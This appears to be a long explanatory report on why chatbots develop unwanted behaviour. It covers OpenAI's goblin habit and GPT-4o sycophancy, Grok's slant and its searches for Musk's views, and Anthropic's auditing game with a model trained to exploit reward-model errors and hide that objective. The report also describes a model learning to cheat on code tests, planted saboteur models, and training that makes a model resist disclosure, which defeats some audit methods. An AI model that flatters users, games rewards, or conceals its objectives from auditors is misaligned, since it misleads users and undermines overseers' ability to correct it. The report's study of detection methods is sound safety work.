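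Independent researchers have since tested whether a goblin habit spreads this way. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins. They used one system prompt throughout each training run, then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others.

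More distinctive prompts limited the habit's spread to other prompts. One of them was the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt. After training with it, the model mentioned goblins at a rate 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. The researchers then trained in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with one of three specific prompts.

| Training | Goblin mentions under the specific prompt | Goblin mentions under other prompts |
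|---|---|---|
| **No system prompt only** | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| **Specific prompt only** | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| **No system prompt, then specific prompt** | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In a fresh model, training with a specific prompt had almost no effect under other prompts. In a model that already mentioned goblins by default, the same training raised mentions under other prompts by more than 20 points. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that affects its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training in a setting close to the default changes this persona, while training in a distant setting mostly changes behaviour in that setting. They measured distance by comparing the model's internal activity with and without each prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, habits learned further from the default tended to spread less, with correlations of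 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

These experiments used fine-tuning on examples, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. The same researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could cheat on. It learned to cheat on about 50 percent of problems under a prompt that told it to write correct code, and on about 54 percent under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A rewarded behaviour can spread very widely, but the behaviour, the prompt and the training method all differed from the goblin experiments, so it is unclear which of them explains the different result.

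A habit learned in one setting can spread, then, but it does not have to. Developers may also be able to contain it. In another test, Zhao and colleagues penalized the model during training for changing the answers that it gave with no system prompt:

total loss = loss on the goblin examples + change in the answers given without a prompt

Training reduces the total, so the model had to learn the habit without changing its ordinary answers. Goblin mentions fell from 39 percent to under 5 percent under other prompts and stayed at about 60 percent under the training prompt.

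### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI thinks it made the problem worse by reusing models' answers. Developers often fine-tune models on answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 100 of which mention goblins, and staff keep 2,000 of them as examples. If the reward makes goblin answers twice as likely to be kept, about 40 of the 2,000 examples will mention goblins, doubling the share from 1 to 2 percent. A model that learns from those examples will mention goblins more often, and some of its answers may become examples too. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model will also learn the words as part of its ordinary style. This would be much like the first stage of the two-stage experiment, whose second stage trained the model further with a specific prompt and spread the habit everywhere.

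This loop is the least well supported part of OpenAI's explanation. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found "many" examples with goblins and gremlins, but the company gave no count and did not say how many it would have expected without the loop. It also did not report training a model without those examples to see whether the habit disappeared.

GPT-5.5 shows that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality. When OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never offered it, yet still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff found the cause after GPT-5.5's training had begun, too late to keep the habit out. The habit could have come from the old reward, the reused examples or both.

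OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, the absence of goblins in a later model would not show which change mattered more. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it resorted to an instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI explained it. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI has published a command that deletes the instruction.

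The playful style was a designed objective, and the creature words were an emergent tendency. OpenAI says it rewarded the creature words "unknowingly", and it is hard to see what the company would have gained by doing so on purpose. After the November 2025 count, they became a foreseen side effect, though a trivial one. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the models mentioned goblins in order to earn a reward, and testing for that would require different experiments.

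### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained of absurd praise, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. OpenAI said the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

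OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

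Rewards can combine to produce flattery even when the main reward favours honesty. Suppose training scores two answers about the soggy cereal cafe, one honest and one flattering. OpenAI has not published its scores or weights, so the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Few people would pay for soggy cereal."** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
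| **"It has potential."** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up more than a third of that total. The engineer who sets that weight may only intend to catch bad answers, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's evidence for this explanation is weaker than its evidence about the goblins. It called the explanation an "early assessment" and published no measurements of flattery before and after the update, nor any test with the thumbs signal removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update reached much the same conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their reporting confirms what the company believed but adds no data.

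The explanation also does not account for flattery in the version that OpenAI went back to, which dated from late March and which staff called GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those updates included GG. OpenAI introduced the new reward signal in April, so it cannot have caused flattery in GG. User feedback may have contributed in some earlier form, since OpenAI said in its first explanation that it normally uses thumbs clicks to teach its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the company's fuller account to mean that it had never before used the clicks as an additional reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

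### Whether OpenAI foresaw the flattery

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Managers released the model on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI called wrong a week later.

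Employees gave The New York Times a more specific account. They knew the update as HH, and four of them said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said this team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if the team named the problem in Slack but the formal test results mentioned only the model's tone. If the employees are right, OpenAI released HH after its own specialists had specifically identified sycophancy.

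On either account, the flattery was a side effect that OpenAI could have predicted. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking about training chatbots to keep people coming back, so her remark is evidence that people at the company understood the general danger, but not that they predicted what HH would do.

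The clearest case of a foreseen side effect came after the rollback. Altman had publicly acknowledged that GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI kept it as the default for months because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A less validating model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three people who died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Those cases involved more than one version of the model, and nobody has shown how many of them the flattery caused.

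A rise in usage is not evidence that anyone wanted the praise itself, so it doesn't show that OpenAI designed the flattery to bring people back. The choice of HH does look a lot like the test of Marlow's closing offers, but OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery, and the company withdrew HH within days of releasing it. OpenAI did want the extra usage, and it still did in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

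### What an outsider can check

Outsiders noticed the creature words before OpenAI explained them. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instruction against creatures was in a file the company had posted publicly on GitHub. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from the same week, quotes several attempts at an explanation. Arena, a site where people compare AI models, confirmed from its own traffic that creature words had become more common. Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. Others suspected that the words came from programmers' slang.

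The blogger then gave five GPT models a handful of short prompts, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The blogger concluded that training on feedback probably had not caused the habit, but OpenAI's investigation soon contradicted this. The test was too small to support that conclusion, because even if 26 percent of answers mentioned goblins, a sample of ten would contain none about 5 percent of the time. Several of the prompts also asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor. Alexander's guess was close, although OpenAI has not said whether the scores came from people or from another model.

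With a larger test that collected enough answers from each model, anyone could have measured the rise, added the Nerdy prompt to see how much difference it made, and shown that GPT-5.5 kept the habit without the prompt. Only OpenAI could connect the habit to a reward, because only OpenAI had the scores, the answers from training and the fine-tuning data. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues make OpenAI's account more plausible by showing that such a habit can spread, but they cannot establish why it spread in ChatGPT.

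In the flattery case, the best outside check came from employees who talked to reporters. They described the Slack channel, the daily return figures and the problem with GG, none of which appears in OpenAI's two explanations. Companies have an interest in presenting faults as accidents, so OpenAI's explanations call for caution, as do xAI's explanations of its chatbot Grok. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers is easier to believe because it made the company look worse.

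*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models sooner, whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" them. One of the first six was about a model that had made up a citation. Early reports give outsiders a chance to investigate before the company has settled on an explanation, but OpenAI still decides which incidents to report and what data to include. In the goblin case, it could have published a sample of the paired answers with their reward scores. Outsiders could then have recalculated the 76.2 percent and checked whether the goblin answers were also more playful in other ways.

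## Grok: written instructions and answers that followed its owner's views

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to people who tag it on X. Four times in 2025, people argued publicly over whether Musk or his staff had arranged Grok's answers. Outsiders could check some of these suspicions against Grok's system prompts, which xAI began to publish after the first episode. An instruction in a prompt is direct evidence that somebody wanted the behaviour it describes, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the behaviour was unintended, because the company may have trained it into the model.

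### The edit that xAI called unauthorized

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born there, had made similar claims. According to IT-Online, xAI announced that an unauthorized change to the reply bot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Neowin (2025) reports that the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. and bypassed xAI's code review. The company did not name the person responsible.

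This explanation of the mechanism is believable because off-topic replies that start overnight look like the result of a new instruction. But it may not explain everything Grok wrote that week. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not made clear whether the same edit was responsible.

The instruction to give a specific political answer was plainly a designed objective, but it is less clear whose objective it was. If xAI's account is accurate, one employee wanted the replies, and the managers who normally control the prompt had not approved the edit and removed it. In that case, xAI as a company did not design Grok to talk about white genocide. The employee may have acted from personal conviction or to please Musk. If the aim was to please Musk, his views would explain the edit even if he never asked for it.

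Blaming an individual is also a weaker excuse the second time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After that, managers knew that one person could rewrite the prompt. They could have predicted another unauthorized edit, though they may not have foreseen the subject of the one in May.

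Software teams routinely record who made each edit, when, and who reviewed it, so xAI's internal change log should show whether the edit really bypassed review and how long managers left it in place. It would not show a conversation in which somebody asked for the edit. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, which keeps a dated history of changes. Outsiders can use that history to see what changed and roughly when, but not who wanted the change.

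### The antisemitic posts

On 6 July 2025 xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt, including an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Fortune, 2025) and another not to avoid politically incorrect claims that Grok could substantiate. Two days later, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The timing made the instruction on political incorrectness an obvious possible cause.

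xAI blamed different text. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Staff ran *ablations*, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones produce an effect, and identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo the hatred already in a thread when it should have refused.

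Ablation is the right kind of test, but in its statement xAI gave no results and did not say whether the lines from 6 July were present during the tests. If they were, the posts may have required both sets of instructions. On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so it evidently did not consider that permission dangerous by itself.

Willison found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for its worst failure, did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Two months earlier, xAI had promised to let the public review every change. Willison argued that the company should publish new prompts automatically instead of updating the collection by hand. Such a record is good evidence that a company used the instructions it contains, but poor evidence that it used no others.

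Somebody at xAI wrote the three lines and presumably wanted Grok to be blunt and engaging. They included no instruction to praise Hitler, so if xAI's account is right, the antisemitism was an emergent tendency that arose from how the model applied designed instructions. It was also predictable, because a bot instructed to match the tone of posts on X will sometimes encounter posts by extremists. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That fits this mechanism but puts too much of the blame on users, because some of the Nazi references appeared in replies to people who had not asked for them.

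### Edits that followed Musk's complaints

There is better evidence that a broader change in Grok's politics that summer was intended. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When another user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WBUR (2025) reports that the answer changed to low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his.

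The New York Times tested whether the prompts could explain such changes, as The Decoder describes in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface that developers use to connect software to a model. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the prompt from 6 July, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version of Grok without the editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

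The same questions got different answers under different prompts, which is strong evidence that the prompts changed the answers, provided that the underlying model stayed the same. Musk's public promises show which direction he wanted. Together, the two pieces of evidence establish that part of Grok's rightward slant in July 2025 was a designed objective, and in this case the intent was Musk's rather than an unnamed employee's.

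His control was limited, however. The Times also found that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Probably no one at xAI wanted that. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify what counts as incorrect, so the model's answers depend partly on its training.

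### Searches for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". It also looked for his views when a reporter asked about US immigration policy, but The Decoder notes that it did not do so for a question about the best type of mango.

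On request, Grok repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt told Grok to use sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its own opinion. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

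The absence of an instruction to search for Musk's posts does not rule out training as the cause. If xAI had rewarded answers that agreed with him, Grok could have learned to run these searches, and reading its prompt would not reveal this.

Willison's next test favours the inference account. When he replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. The reworded question does not ask for Grok's own opinion, so the inference account gives it no reason to search for its owner's. A model trained to agree with Musk would have had as much reason to search for his views as before. But this compares single runs of a system whose answers vary. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

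Grok's displayed reasoning is also ambiguous. In Willison's run, it gave Musk's "influence" as the reason for checking his views and did not mention that he owned the company. xAI may have had better evidence, but its statement included none and did not explain why Grok treated the company's opinion as a substitute for its own. Training could have encouraged Grok to speak for xAI without any examples that mentioned Musk, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

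A better experiment would use the API to tell Grok that another company had built it, then ask the same questions several hundred times. If Grok infers whose views to follow, it should search for Musk less often and start searching for the other company's founder. If it kept searching for Musk, training would be a likelier cause, although Grok might also have learned in training who made it. xAI could also check whether agreement with Musk raised reward scores, as OpenAI checked its scores for goblins.

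On present evidence, the searches were probably an emergent tendency. xAI responded by adding a line telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This remedy does not show whether the searches were designed or emergent, because an instruction can suppress a trained habit as well as an inferred one.

It is harder to say whether Grok was pursuing a goal. Searching for an opinion in order to match it is closer to goal-directed behaviour than anything in X's feed, because the search is a step towards an end. In the run that ended with "Palestine", Grok found no relevant posts of its own on X, then looked for its past statements elsewhere on the web. That suggests it was trying to find an opinion it could present as its own, and that Musk was only one possible source, but a few runs cannot establish this.

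### Praise that nobody has explained

In November 2025, Grok described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Musk said that people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) treats the episode as an unexpected result of imposing an ideology on a model, but gives no evidence of how that happened.

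Some of the praise could have come from leading questions, a hidden instruction, a reward for favourable answers about Musk, or training on posts by his admirers. Musk had reportedly made engineers boost his posts on X in 2023, so an order to praise him is not far-fetched, but no document or witness supports it. The answers also embarrassed him, so it is unlikely that anyone wanted these particular ones.

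Researchers could narrow the possible causes by asking Grok the same questions about other famous people. If Grok praised them as extravagantly as it praised Musk, the wording of the questions would be the likely cause. If only Musk received such praise, researchers could repeat the test without the system prompt. Until someone publishes such evidence, the cause remains unknown.

### Grok's slant in 2026

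The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran the most detailed recent test of Grok's politics. On 21 October 2026, before the US midterm elections, they asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. They asked about each race three times through the API, with web search on, and required a single name as the answer. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives counts from which the full results can be calculated.

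| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Republican** | 952 | 29 |
| **Democrat** | 86 | 1,082 |
| **Other** | 24 | 13 |
| **Refused** | 375 | 313 |
| **Total** | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Of the answers that named a major-party candidate, 92 percent of Grok's named the Republican and 97 percent of GPT's named the Democrat. GPT's slant was slightly stronger, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended it, which is a reason not to infer intent from a lopsided result. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to answer the same question.

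The two slants seem to have different sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that with search off, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of 30 races, while Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. With search on, Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes largely from the trained model, whereas Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

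That conclusion is reasonable for GPT but less certain for Grok. A refusal hides any preference the model has, and training may have shaped which terms Grok searches for. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These could be political instructions or a description of how to use the search tool. Publishing them would let outsiders check which they are.

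By contrast, Grok had the highest pass rate of five models in another 2026 test, a political neutrality benchmark published by the company Vetto. The benchmark consisted of 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 57 percent. The two tests' results can both be right, because staying neutral in a conversation is a different task from choosing a candidate on demand, and the tests used different versions of Grok. Vetto used other AI models as judges and acknowledges that they may have political biases.

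Official investigations have not settled whether xAI intended the slant. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 statement on ideological distortion in AI mentions the company only in a footnote, according to The New Republic. French prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025 over alleged bias in its algorithm and widened the inquiry after Grok posted Holocaust denial, which is illegal in France, according to DW. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over in May and that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, xAI and others under formal investigation. Musk has called the inquiry politically motivated.

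One of the French allegations is that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce Holocaust denial, according to Quartz (2026). Proof of this would show that such output was a foreseen side effect, but not that anyone wanted it.

Two American lawsuits rely more directly on written instructions. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, over sexualized images of real people, including children, that Grok had generated. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of choosing weak safeguards to attract users. The complaints cite safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily refer to a minor. If the quotations are accurate, somebody chose to resolve doubtful cases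 leniently. The states will need other evidence, such as emails or testimony, to prove the commercial motive.

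## Anthropic's auditing game: finding an objective that was planted

When xAI or OpenAI explains why its chatbot behaved in some way, outsiders can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but they can't check it against a known answer. Anthropic created a case where the answer was known. One group of its researchers secretly trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and other researchers then had to work out what was wrong with the model.

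Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) presents the exercise as practice for *alignment audits*, systematic investigations of whether a model has objectives its developers or users would not want. Three of the four teams found the *hidden objective*, a goal a model pursues but does not disclose when asked. Later experiments show that success in such games depends heavily on how the objective got into the model.

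### How Anthropic planted the objective

Anthropic began with Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 errors it had invented and attributed to reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even recipes for savory dishes such as omelettes. Another was that they prefer answers that state the atomic number of every chemical element mentioned.

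The training had three parts:

1. Researchers trained the model on documents that another model had written, such as blog posts and academic papers, which described the 52 errors as facts. These documents taught the model what reward models supposedly like, but did not by themselves make it act on the information.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, so that it did put chocolate in omelettes.
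3. They trained it never to give the reason. Without this step, the model readily said that it was after a high score.

The third part was consistent with the story in the documents, because one of the 52 invented errors was that reward models penalize answers that admit to flaws in training.

### The five errors left out of training

A model trained this way might have learned 47 separate habits or a single objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Its behaviour on the 47 errors would be the same either way, just as an agent that seeks a coin and one that goes to the coin's usual spot behave the same until somebody moves the coin.

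Anthropic had therefore left five errors out of the second part of the training. One was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. Colour words in Spanish have nothing in common with chocolate in omelettes except the claim that both earn high scores, so a model that aims at high scores has a reason to add them, while a model with 47 separate habits does not. Anthropic tested the model on the five held-out errors and on new ones introduced only during the test, and found that it generally exploited them.

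The documents might have produced this result on their own, if reading about colour words many times made the model use them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* by repeating the experiment and testing the model after each stage of training. The model exploited the held-out errors more often after it had practised exploiting the others, which the documents alone cannot explain.

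Anthropic also trained a version of the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, and that version did not extend its behaviour to the held-out errors. Similar training examples can therefore produce either a general objective or something closer to a list of habits, depending on the training method.

The test cannot fully establish that the model seeks a high score. The model may instead have learned to treat any preference of a reward model as an instruction about style. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the model another way to raise its score, such as editing the file that records it. Tests for reward-seeking in ordinary models face the same difficulty.

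### The blind game

The researchers who trained the model formed a "red team." They gave the model to four "blue teams," and a strict information barrier kept those teams from learning how it had been made. The blue teams had different levels of access, and all but one could see a representative sample of the training data.

After open investigation, the red team told each blue team about one of the model's 52 odd behaviours. The teams had to explain that behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors.

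The three teams with access to the data won, and the team without it failed. The winners found the small part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model about errors in reward models. One researcher on the best-performing team found those documents in 90 minutes.

One team is too few to separate the effect of data access from that of skill or luck, even though access looks decisive here. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

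### How the teams searched

The simplest methods were behavioural. Auditors chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe. When they asked why, it answered vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used *prefilling*, writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When the opening looked like a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

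Chatbots learn to answer as an assistant, but a related technique has the model write the user's side of the conversation too. Anthropic had trained the assistant to keep the secret but had not trained the model for the user's role. When the model wrote both sides, its imaginary user sometimes asked pointed questions about the hidden objective. According to figures that Sheshadri and colleagues cite from the original experiment, only 1.2 percent of these samples revealed something about the errors, compared with 11.4 percent when the model continued a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour.

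Auditors who have the training data can use *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. This works if the auditor already suspects the right subject. A search for text about AI models with worrying behaviours finds the documents about reward models, but a search with the chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes.

The winning team used a *sparse autoencoder*, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. As a language model processes each piece of text, it produces long lists of numbers, its *activations*. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a large stock of *features*, using only a few at a time. Its training minimizes

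error in the rebuilt activations + λ × total strength of the active features,

where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The first term stops the autoencoder from discarding information, and the second pushes it to describe each moment with a handful of features. Many of these match a recognizable concept. Researchers work out which concept by reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly.

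The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until it found one for errors in reward models, which led it to documents about those errors. Anthropic later found that semantic search with the same sentence turned up the documents just as well, so the team could have found them without looking inside the model. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the tool can extract a secret from a model.

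The omelette is a better test because semantic search fails on it. While the model wrote the recipe, features for errors in reward models were active alongside the expected ones for cooking. By switching those features off and on, researchers established that they caused the model to add chocolate. This experiment connects what the model learned to what it did, while a suspicious document shows only what a model could have learned. However, Anthropic had trained its autoencoder on the invented documents, so an outside auditor might not have had such a convenient tool.

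### The open replication

In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released a public version of the model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. In each pair, the favoured answer exploited more of the errors.

The researchers then had Claude invent ways to make the model disclose its objective, and trained the model to resist them. Disclosures fell almost to zero. The role-playing tricks also stopped working, although the training had not targeted them specifically. Methods that depend on a model accidentally revealing its objective may therefore fail against one trained more thoroughly to conceal it.

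An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents still had one feature that was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The same feature was active on the documents that described the errors. Because one feature was active for such different behaviours, they may have a common cause.

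The evidence is weaker than that from Anthropic's omelette experiment. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so it has no single clear meaning, and the researchers report no attempt to switch it off. They found it by looking at the 20 strongest features across their own training prompts, and they say they do not know whether it would have helped an auditing team.

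### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reported using AI agents instead, which could start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the original game in 13 percent of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another layer of the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new game.

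Two other agents had narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and 88 percent of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of probing conversations and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The harmless models matter because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every saboteur. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their objective, so the result does not extend to models that do.

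### Comparing a clean and an altered model

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed. Researchers call this *model diffing* and have used it to compare versions of one model as well as models from different developers, including Chinese and US ones.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the models' predictions. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Their method feeds both models the same ordinary web text and computes, for each token,

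change = score in the altered model − score in the original model.

At each position in the text, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. For example, neither model would write "chocolate" next in a passage about a bus timetable, but if the word's score rises there and in hundreds of other unrelated passages, the new training probably involved chocolate.

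On the open replication, this method produced words related to at least a third of the 52 errors, including "chocolate", "atomic" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", which points to the common theme. Spanish and multilingual text produced words for colours, which exposed one of the held-out errors. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in any audit because it is simple and worked well in their tests.

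A word list identifies the subject of the training better than the objective. The replication's list also contained "math", which matches an invented preference for telling users that maths can be difficult. Someone who already has the list of errors can see the connection, but an auditor who saw only "math" would probably suspect training on arithmetic.

Other methods compare models' internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between a model's activations before and after finetuning over the first five tokens of random web text. Adding that difference back to the finetuned model made it write text resembling its training data, even when the request was unrelated. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject of the training as one that could only chat with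 the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

The researchers took this as a warning. Intensive training on one subject leaves traces of that subject in everything the model processes, and they suspect overfitting is the cause. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace. Planted objectives may therefore be easier to find than tendencies that arise in broad training.

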